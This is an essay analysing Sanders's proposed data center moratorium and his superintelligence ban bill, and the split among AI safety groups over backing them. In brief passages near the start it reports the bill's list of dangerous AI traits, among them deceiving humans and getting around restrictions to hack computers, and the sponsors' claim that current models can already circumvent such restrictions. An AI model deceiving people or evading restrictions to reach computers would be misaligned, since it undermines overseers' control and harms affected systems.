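The ban covers more than the title suggests. It also applies to any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic," meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, as the libertarian magazine Reason reports in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The bill lists six such traits, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. They include the ability to:

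- automate or greatly accelerate AI research
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

The last three are in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The pause on advanced AI would last until the new department had issued safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before starting work on a model and get the department's approval before releasing it to the public. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders' office three weeks earlier, also lists a "corporate death penalty," which normally means forced dissolution. The data center bill has no such penalties.

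Unlike a compute cap, the ban on superintelligence depends on what a system can do. A developer can calculate how many operations a training run will use, but may not know whether a model can deceive people or hack into computers until it exists. To reject a plan as dangerous, the department would have to predict the model's abilities. But a ban based on abilities would still apply if someone found a way to train a dangerous model with very little compute.

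The bill might also apply to models that companies already sell. Reason notes that the sponsors said in their press release that current models can automate research to build smarter AI and can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers. If that is right, a company could break the law by continuing to possess those models. That would disrupt AI services far more than either a construction freeze or the MIRI cap. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, but its list of traits seems to cover the leading ones.

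The same evidence is a problem for a training cap. Barnett would let people keep using existing models because he assumes they are not catastrophically dangerous, but he counts models as dangerous if they can substantially help develop more dangerous ones. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, according to Reason. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If models can do much of the work of improving algorithms, a cap on training would not be enough, and inspectors would have to monitor inference too.

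Destroying a dangerous model would also be difficult. According to the sponsors' summary, the department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but Barnett writes that nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model, because training normally produces many copies on many chips.

If Congress passed both of Sanders's bills, the two pauses would end separately. The new department could end the pause on development by issuing its rules. Its approval process might also meet part of the data center bill's first condition, that the government review AI products before their release. It would not meet the economic and local conditions, so the construction freeze would continue, but companies could resume training advanced models in their existing data centers once the development pause ended.

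If Congress passed only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, companies could presumably keep building data centers during the pause. They would then have much more compute when the department let them resume development, as in the example of the cap. A construction freeze would reduce this overhang, which is a reasonable argument for combining the two bills, though a limit on chip purchases could also reduce it without stopping work on half-built sites.

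In November, Casar said a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, should be a priority in the new Congress and might win Republican support. When an interviewer asked how such a bill would work, he pointed to the September bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement once but does not define it, according to Reason.

### Whether a freeze could be a first step toward a cap

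A freeze would help inspectors in some ways. It would fix the number of large American AI data centers, so officials could list them, install monitoring equipment and train staff without keeping up with dozens of new sites. Barnett thinks a future cap would be easier to enforce if chips were kept in a small number of large data centers. He recommends that governments discourage chip sales to small buyers and have those buyers rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. A freeze would also push many customers to rent, since newcomers could not build large sites of their own.

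A construction freeze would also give engineers time to develop better monitoring tools. But those tools would be built into new chips, which the Sanders bill would probably stop owners from installing in existing data centers. Congress would need to make an exception for chips that replace old ones without adding computing power.

In other ways, a freeze could make a cap harder to enforce. The bill's hardware test applies only above 20 megawatts, enough for thousands of GPUs, while the MIRI draft would require monitoring for anything above 16 H100s. Developers might build many sites just under the 20-megawatt threshold and argue that none of them ran AI "at scale." They would also have more reason to develop methods for training one model across many sites. Barnett lists progress in these methods as one of the main ways governments could lose the ability to enforce a cap, because a developer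 could use them to link small, unmonitored clusters.

A freeze without an export ban would be worse still, because it would send chips to countries where American inspectors have no authority. Barnett thinks the spread of hardware is hard to reverse. Even with the ban, companies might stockpile unregistered chips in American warehouses.

It is also uncertain whether a freeze would lead Congress to adopt a cap. A freeze would give AI companies a reason to accept regulation in exchange for permission to build, and Congress could include a cap in that deal. But the bill does not make a cap a condition for ending the freeze. Congress could meet the bill's condition on AI safety by requiring approval before a model's release, while still letting companies train any model for their own use. Supporters of the freeze who cared mainly about electricity bills would have little reason to insist on a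 cap.

Congress could make the freeze more useful as a first step by expanding the reporting requirements. If the secretary of energy's quarterly reports to Congress also covered the number and type of chips at each site, their largest users and any chips in storage, the government would have the beginnings of a chip registry. It could keep the commercially sensitive parts confidential.

However, none of this requires a freeze, because Congress could order companies to register their chips while they continue to build. Barnett recommends starting with such measures because they would cost relatively little and preserve the option of stricter limits later. A registry bill would also avoid many objections to a moratorium, since it would not halt construction jobs or make AI services scarcer. For people who mainly want a cap, it looks like a better first step than a moratorium.

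## What AI safety groups and writers have said, and why they disagree

People who think AI could cause human extinction are divided over the Sanders bill, even though its sponsors share that fear. Some would welcome almost anything that slows AI down. Others think a construction freeze would gain little time and make better laws harder to pass.

### Where the organizations stand

It is unclear whether the best-known AI safety organizations support the bill. Most campaign for limits on training or a ban on superintelligence, and a group can want either without wanting to stop construction.

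The Future of Life Institute does not support a moratorium on data center construction, although the sponsors of the U.S. Senate bill quote two of its publications in the bill's findings. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to "institute a moratorium" on such training if the labs did not stop quickly. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Neither document asks for a halt to building data centers, so signing one of them was not an endorsement of the bill.

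Other groups also have aims that a freeze would not achieve. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a worldwide halt to frontier training, but its researchers' draft treaty would let companies keep building data centers. The volunteer movement PauseAI and its American counterpart, PauseAI US, want an international pause on training the most powerful models. ControlAI lobbies lawmakers to ban superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety is best known for a one-sentence 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sanders's separate bill to ban superintelligence is much closer to what most of these groups want, and a group could support it while opposing the data center bill.

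Encode has mostly worked on laws narrower than a moratorium. It helped pass AI safety laws in California and New York, according to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Encode also takes credit for a provision in a federal defense law that requires the president, not an AI, to make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. This work doesn't show whether Encode supports the moratorium, but a group that gets provisions into defense bills needs backing from both parties.

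Activists have been enthusiastic about Sanders, though not necessarily about his bill. About 200 people attended the Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco on March 21, 2026, four days before he announced the bill. Understanding AI called the protest the largest on AI safety in American history. Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, spoke there. Michaël Trazzi, the head organizer, and others were excited that "we have Bernie on our side."

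But the protesters wanted each AI company to agree to pause if all the others did. Trazzi chose this demand because the companies' leaders and employees might support it. He had made the same demand in September 2025, when he and another protester went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office for two and a half weeks. Four months later, a journalist asked Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every other company joined, and he replied, "I think so." A construction freeze would not meet Hassabis's condition, because it would stop American companies from building whether or not Chinese companies stopped too.

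### The value of a delay

Some supporters of a freeze expect it only to postpone the danger from superhuman AI. They still want the extra years, because a delay is valuable if nobody knows how to make such an AI safe.

How many years depends partly on whether a shortage of compute would slow research as well as training. Barnett's study suggests that many useful ideas need few chips, but other evidence is more encouraging for supporters of a moratorium. Researchers at MIT found that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, in training runs of a quadrillion operations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 30 quadrillion. Extending that trend to 100 sextillion operations, which is far beyond the data, gives a gain of about 20,000-fold. This illustrates how an improvement that looks modest in a small model could be enormous in a large one. Researchers who could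 not keep enlarging their models might never see such gains.

The effect of a freeze would also depend on when it began. Some forecasters estimate that companies would take about four times as long to fully automate coding if growth in compute stopped at the start of 2027, but less than twice as long if it stopped in 2029. A freeze is very unlikely before 2029, so the smaller estimate is the relevant one.

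A more unusual objection to a moratorium comes from people who doubt that large language models can lead to fully general AI. They think companies are spending enormous sums on a dead end, and that a shortage of compute might push them toward a more dangerous approach sooner. But most other approaches would also need GPUs, and companies can already use their AI models to look for new methods. Someone would have to be very confident in this theory to want more data centers because of it.

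Supporters also hope that a freeze would discourage AI development in ways that have little to do with chips. Investors might become more cautious, researchers might choose other careers, and other governments might take the danger more seriously. After passing one ban to prevent dangerous AI, Congress might find it easier to pass others. These effects are speculative, and they depend on people seeing the freeze as a decision about AI, when many of its supporters would see it as one about electricity bills.

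### Whether the bill is really about AI safety

Nat Purser doubts that the bill is mainly about AI safety. In Asterisk, Purser calls its conditions "a progressive policy grab bag" and points out that Sanders's February statement covered the environment and electricity costs first, then jobs, and dangers from AI last. Sanders also cited Denver's moratorium as vindication, although Denver acted because of land use and electricity.

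Asterisk published replies from readers, one of whom objected that Purser had relied on an old statement. By March, the first line of the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office was about "the safety of humanity," and the sponsors' summary of the export ban listed AI safety and existential risk ahead of workers and the environment. The reader thought these were the policies Sanders would be least willing to give up. Purser answered that the parts of the bill with legal force still focus heavily on labor and resource use.

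The reader is right about Sanders's priorities in March, but Purser is right about the bill's text, where only one of the six conditions for ending the freeze concerns the safety of AI products. That condition also covers privacy and civil rights. For a safety group deciding whether to endorse the bill, the text matters more, because other members of Congress would negotiate over the conditions and might not share Sanders's priorities.

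### Allies outside AI safety

AI safety is a small movement. Its largest American protest drew fewer people than the planning meeting in Howell Township. If a small fraction of the people who oppose data centers became interested in the dangers of AI, the movement could grow considerably.

Another reader replied to Purser that people worried about pollution or jobs might listen to a warning about AI if it came from someone who also took their concerns seriously. The reader said the next version of the bill might then include more of the AI policies that Purser wants. The reader compared the bill to the campaign for more housing, which brings together developers, free-market advocates, young renters and some socialists, even though some of them detest each other.

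Understanding AI notes that a combined bill would give people who object to a local data center a halt to construction, and would give advocates of AI safety, child protection and labor rights leverage over the laws Congress would have to pass before construction could resume. Ocasio-Cortez's involvement could also help, because she may run for president in 2028. If she campaigned on the bill, other Democratic candidates might have to explain what they would do about AI.

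One weakness of the housing comparison is that data center opponents and AI safety advocates do not necessarily want the same result. Members of the housing coalition have different motives, but nearly all of them want more homes and would count a new apartment building as a success. A data center that ran on clean power, used little water and lowered local taxes would satisfy many of its neighbors, but a company could still train a dangerous model there.

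Andy Masley, a writer known for correcting exaggerated claims about AI's environmental impact, is also very worried about advanced AI. He thinks the backlash against data centers is a good opportunity to get many more people to think seriously about AI, but is unlikely to do much for safety by itself. On that view, a safety group could speak at a town meeting about a data center without endorsing a national freeze.

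### The political price of a short delay

Opponents within AI safety argue that even a year-long freeze might delay frontier models by only a few months. Those months would be useful only if researchers spent them learning how to control advanced AI, and the bill does not fund such research.

They also worry that a freeze would help weaker developers catch up with the leading labs. Some of the weaker developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware could eventually get a model that helped with bioterrorism or serious cybercrime. However, a Chinese developer unaffected by the freeze would probably reach today's frontier at about the same time with or without it. The freeze would mainly reduce how far ahead the leading labs were by then, which matters if their better models are needed to defend against the weaker ones.

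The political objection is more serious. Most people associate data center moratoria with concerns about water, electricity and noise. If AI safety groups joined the campaign, opponents of regulation could present AI safety as left-wing environmentalism in disguise. Supporters of later proposals, such as a cap on training compute or a treaty on superintelligence, would have to overcome that reputation. The groups would also have less time and fewer political favors to use for other goals, such as persuading legislators to address AI-designed biological weapons.

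Some commentators already link AI safety groups to the moratorium campaign. Dossier's *'Safe and Effective'* calls the campaign a Trojan horse for political censorship and includes Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, in the coalition behind it. The article is hostile commentary and poor evidence of what Tegmark thinks of the bill. But it complains that his ideas have gained support in Florida, a Republican state, through concern about protecting children. A group with support in a Republican state could lose it by appearing to be part of a left-wing campaign.

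These critics would most like the bill to make a pause in AI development a normal subject of debate and then fail. The bill is unlikely to pass soon. One forecaster with a strong record told Understanding AI that its chance of passing was "less than zero." Safety groups therefore mostly have to consider how the bill would affect other legislation until there is a friendlier Congress and president.

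### What a broad coalition would pass

In *Press Play To Continue*, published about a week after Sanders announced the bill, Anton Leicht argues that even people who care only about preventing catastrophe should oppose the moratorium. Leicht thinks AI development is going better than anyone could reasonably have expected. Progress depends on huge data centers, so governments can see who is building advanced AI. Several private companies compete at the frontier, so no single company or government controls it. Democracies also control most of the supply chain. Leicht fears that a pause would end these conditions and that the industry that replaced today's would be harder to govern.

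Leicht's argument about legislation does not depend on that optimism. To pass a moratorium, he argues, AI safety advocates would need the votes of people worried about jobs, bills, the environment and the power of technology companies. Those causes all have more voters and larger lobbies, so a compromise would drop the AI safety provisions first. Politicians would also want a success to campaign on, so they would pass a domestic freeze once they had a majority for it and leave an international treaty for later. He thinks a domestic freeze alone would be worse than no freeze, because AI development would move abroad.

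The later endorsements by Frank Pallone and Josh Hawley fit his prediction, since neither made AI safety rules a condition for ending a moratorium.

Leicht's argument about timing looks weaker. He expected politicians to rush a bill through before the presidential primaries, but with Trump in office until January 2029, they would probably need a veto-proof majority. Safety advocates therefore have at least two years to persuade other countries or write a better bill. That may not be enough time to negotiate a treaty, but they would not have to accept whatever Congress could pass in one election season.

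Leicht does not think the moratorium will make moderate AI proposals look more reasonable, which is a common defense of radical proposals. Mark Warner and John Fetterman, two of the Democratic senators who might have offered a milder version, attacked the whole idea within hours. Other moderates could do the same, since condemning the moratorium is an easy way to show that their own AI proposals are not hostile to growth. A moderate who did borrow from Sanders would probably choose the popular message about jobs and leave out the one about extinction.

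Events since then have been mixed. Pallone's plan to try for rules first was a milder version, but it had little to do with AI safety. Greg Casar's proposed "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement is a better example for defenders of the moratorium because it is narrower and aimed directly at dangerous AI. But it grew out of the superintelligence bill, so it is weak evidence on whether a fight over data centers leads to AI safety laws.

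California offers a more hopeful precedent, in which a failed bill led to later laws. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an ambitious AI safety bill that Encode had cosponsored. California later passed SB 53, a weaker safety law. Revanur told Qureshi in May 2026 that the first bill's failure had helped make the second possible. Illinois then went further than California by requiring outside audits.

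However, SB 1047 was about AI model safety from the beginning, so a weaker version was still an AI safety law. A weaker moratorium could be a two-year pause to study water use, which is the problem Leicht describes. Supporters could reduce this problem by refusing to back any version without certain provisions. Encode has what Revanur calls "very clear internal bright lines" to keep its partners from diluting its aims. A safety group could decide, for example, to withdraw its support if Congress dropped the export ban, but this would matter only if the bill's other supporters needed the group's votes or money.

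Revanur and Leicht also draw different lessons from the fight over preemption, the attempt in Congress to block states from regulating AI. Revanur credits a coalition of conservatives, grieving mothers, performers and safety researchers with stopping preemption so far. Leicht agrees that the coalition worked, but thinks this was because stopping a bill is easier than writing one. Members of a coalition can oppose the same bill for different reasons, but supporters of a moratorium have to agree on what would end it.

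Leicht proposes to move more slowly. Governments would first require transparency, safety reports and whistleblower protections, and hire staff who could use the information. They would then build a market of independent auditors for AI companies. Finally, they would pass targeted laws to fix the problems the auditors found. He thinks this could happen within months to years. Someone who expects superintelligence in two or three years could reasonably find that too slow, and nothing in the plan would stop a company in the meantime.

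### Regulating AI through buildings

Purser's main objection is that the freeze is too indirect. The government would regulate buildings to limit compute, and limit compute to slow AI, which Purser calls a "double-bank shot." Either step could fail. Companies might build abroad, or they might make better models with the chips they already had. Nuclear nonproliferation has worked fairly well because weapons need rare materials that governments can control. Apart from advanced chips, a data center needs only land, electricity, cooling and fiber-optic cable, which are available in many countries.

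A reader replied that this overlooked the export ban, which made the bill "the closest thing to a pause anyone in office is offering." The reader also disputed that using export controls this way would waste American influence, because China was already trying as hard as it could to make its own chips. Purser conceded that the bill would slow AI a little if it could pass, but argued that a shrinking lead in chips was all the more reason to use that lead only for AI safety.

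The export ban addresses much of Purser's point about relocation, but not the second step, from limiting compute to slowing AI.

Purser would rather regulate AI directly. Congress could give a national AI safety institute the money and authority to run mandatory evaluations of frontier models. Congress could also protect employees who report dangers and tighten export controls on chips without the bill's other conditions. For workers who lose their jobs to AI, Purser recommends better unemployment insurance and support for skilled trades. Most of these measures are compatible with a construction freeze, but Purser worries that putting so many problems into one bill makes Congress less likely to solve any of them.

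Purser is less certain than Leicht about the political effects. A moratorium led by progressives could turn AI safety into a left-wing issue just when it needs support from both parties. It could also prompt Republicans to think more carefully about AI regulation, or Democrats to write better bills. Among Republicans, the Trump administration has so far been hostile and Hawley has been in favor.

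### Water, party politics and distrust on the left

Some safety advocates hesitate to join the campaign because they think one of its most popular arguments, about water use, is wrong. Data centers use little water compared with farms or factories. Still, almost two-thirds of the speakers in Howell Township mentioned water, and a Heatmap analysis cited by Understanding AI found that water was the most common reason for local opposition in press reports nationwide.

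An AI safety group may lose more credibility by repeating a bad statistic than an ordinary campaign would. Outsiders can't easily check its main claim, that future AI systems could kill everyone, so they have to decide whether to trust the people making it. Revanur says AI safety circles value "sharp, unsparing analytical thinking" while politics rewards persuasion, and that getting good at one can make people worse at the other. A safety group could support the moratorium without mentioning water, but it would be campaigning alongside people who talk about little else.

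Opponents of data centers have their own reasons to avoid a partisan campaign. The New Republic's *What Bernie and AOC Get Wrong About Data Centers* argues that local coalitions succeed because they belong to neither the left nor the right, and that progressives could squander this advantage. Teirstein and Yoder (2026) report in *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* that some experts wonder how long the issue can escape the usual party divisions. If a bill by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez drove conservatives out of the movement, AI safety groups that had joined it to reach a wider public would lose part of that audience.

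The two sides have also competed in elections. In North Carolina's fourth congressional district, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam against Representative Valerie Foushee, whose backers included a super PAC led by Brad Carson, a prominent AI safety advocate. Foushee narrowly won the Democratic primary in March 2026. In San Francisco, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, ran for Congress against Saikat Chakrabarti, Ocasio-Cortez's former chief of staff.

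Contests like these can leave lasting distrust. Semafor's *Sanders-backed progressives try to make AI the new AIPAC* reports that an AI industry PAC supported the incumbent against Allam. Whether or not this was Carson's group, Allam's supporters could easily conclude that AI safety advocates and AI companies were on the same side. The article also describes how progressives discredit attacks by pointing to who paid for them, as they have with AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying group. An AI safety PAC that spends against Sanders's candidates risks the same treatment, which would make it harder to work with him on legislation.

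Many people on the left are also suspicious of warnings about extinction. Some think AI companies exaggerate the power of their products and talk of superintelligence is part of the hype. Brian Merchant, who writes about technology and labor, told Understanding AI that Sanders's comments about existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left." They worry more about employers using AI to replace or monitor workers, which unions have often fought through contracts. Hollywood writers and actors, for instance, won some control over how studios use AI by striking in 2023.

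The suspicion is mutual. PauseAI and Pull the Plug, a left-leaning group, held a protest in the United Kingdom on February 28, 2026. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who believes AI could end humanity, attended and found most of the speeches "frankly dumb." He thought groups that disagree deeply should be able to work together on a shared aim, but felt he was supporting general hostility toward big technology companies. This is one person's account of one protest, but a years-long freeze would need its supporters to keep working together throughout, despite many disagreements about what should end it.

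### Sanders's turn toward a direct ban

After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, there were more incidents and several resignations at AI companies. It is unclear whether these events changed any safety organization's view of the data center bill, but Sanders began asking for more direct limits on AI. In August he wrote to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, quoting their own safety pledges and demanding that they pause AI development, according to *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building* (Stanciuc, 2026). The superintelligence bill followed in September.

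In a Senate speech on December 1, Sanders said he looked forward to passing legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). He also treated the midterm votes on data centers as a message that Congress should stand up to technology companies. By Giella's count, voters had passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centers, slightly more than Edwards counted. But those measures were about local construction, and some people who voted for them may not object to advanced AI.

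The superintelligence bill weakens one of the best arguments for endorsing the freeze. In the spring, a safety advocate could say that the data center bill was the closest thing in Congress to an AI pause. The superintelligence bill, which Sanders himself offered in September, is much closer. A group that wants to stop dangerous training can support that bill, or a clearer version of it, without taking a position on water or utility rates.

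Safety groups may also depend less on the data center movement to introduce people to their concerns. In a Politico poll that Giella cites, about two in three Americans said there was at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Otterbein and Thompson (2026), in *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development*, reported that some Democratic strategists feared their party would be unprepared for the issue in the next presidential election.

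But telling a pollster that AI is dangerous takes much less commitment than sitting through a planning meeting until 2 a.m. Opponents of data centers have local organizations and a record of winning, which AI safety groups mostly lack. The two movements could still trade support, with safety groups backing a construction freeze and data center opponents backing a ban on superintelligence. Safety groups would get more from that deal than from endorsing the data center bill alone, though they would still have to defend a freeze that many of their members consider a mistake.
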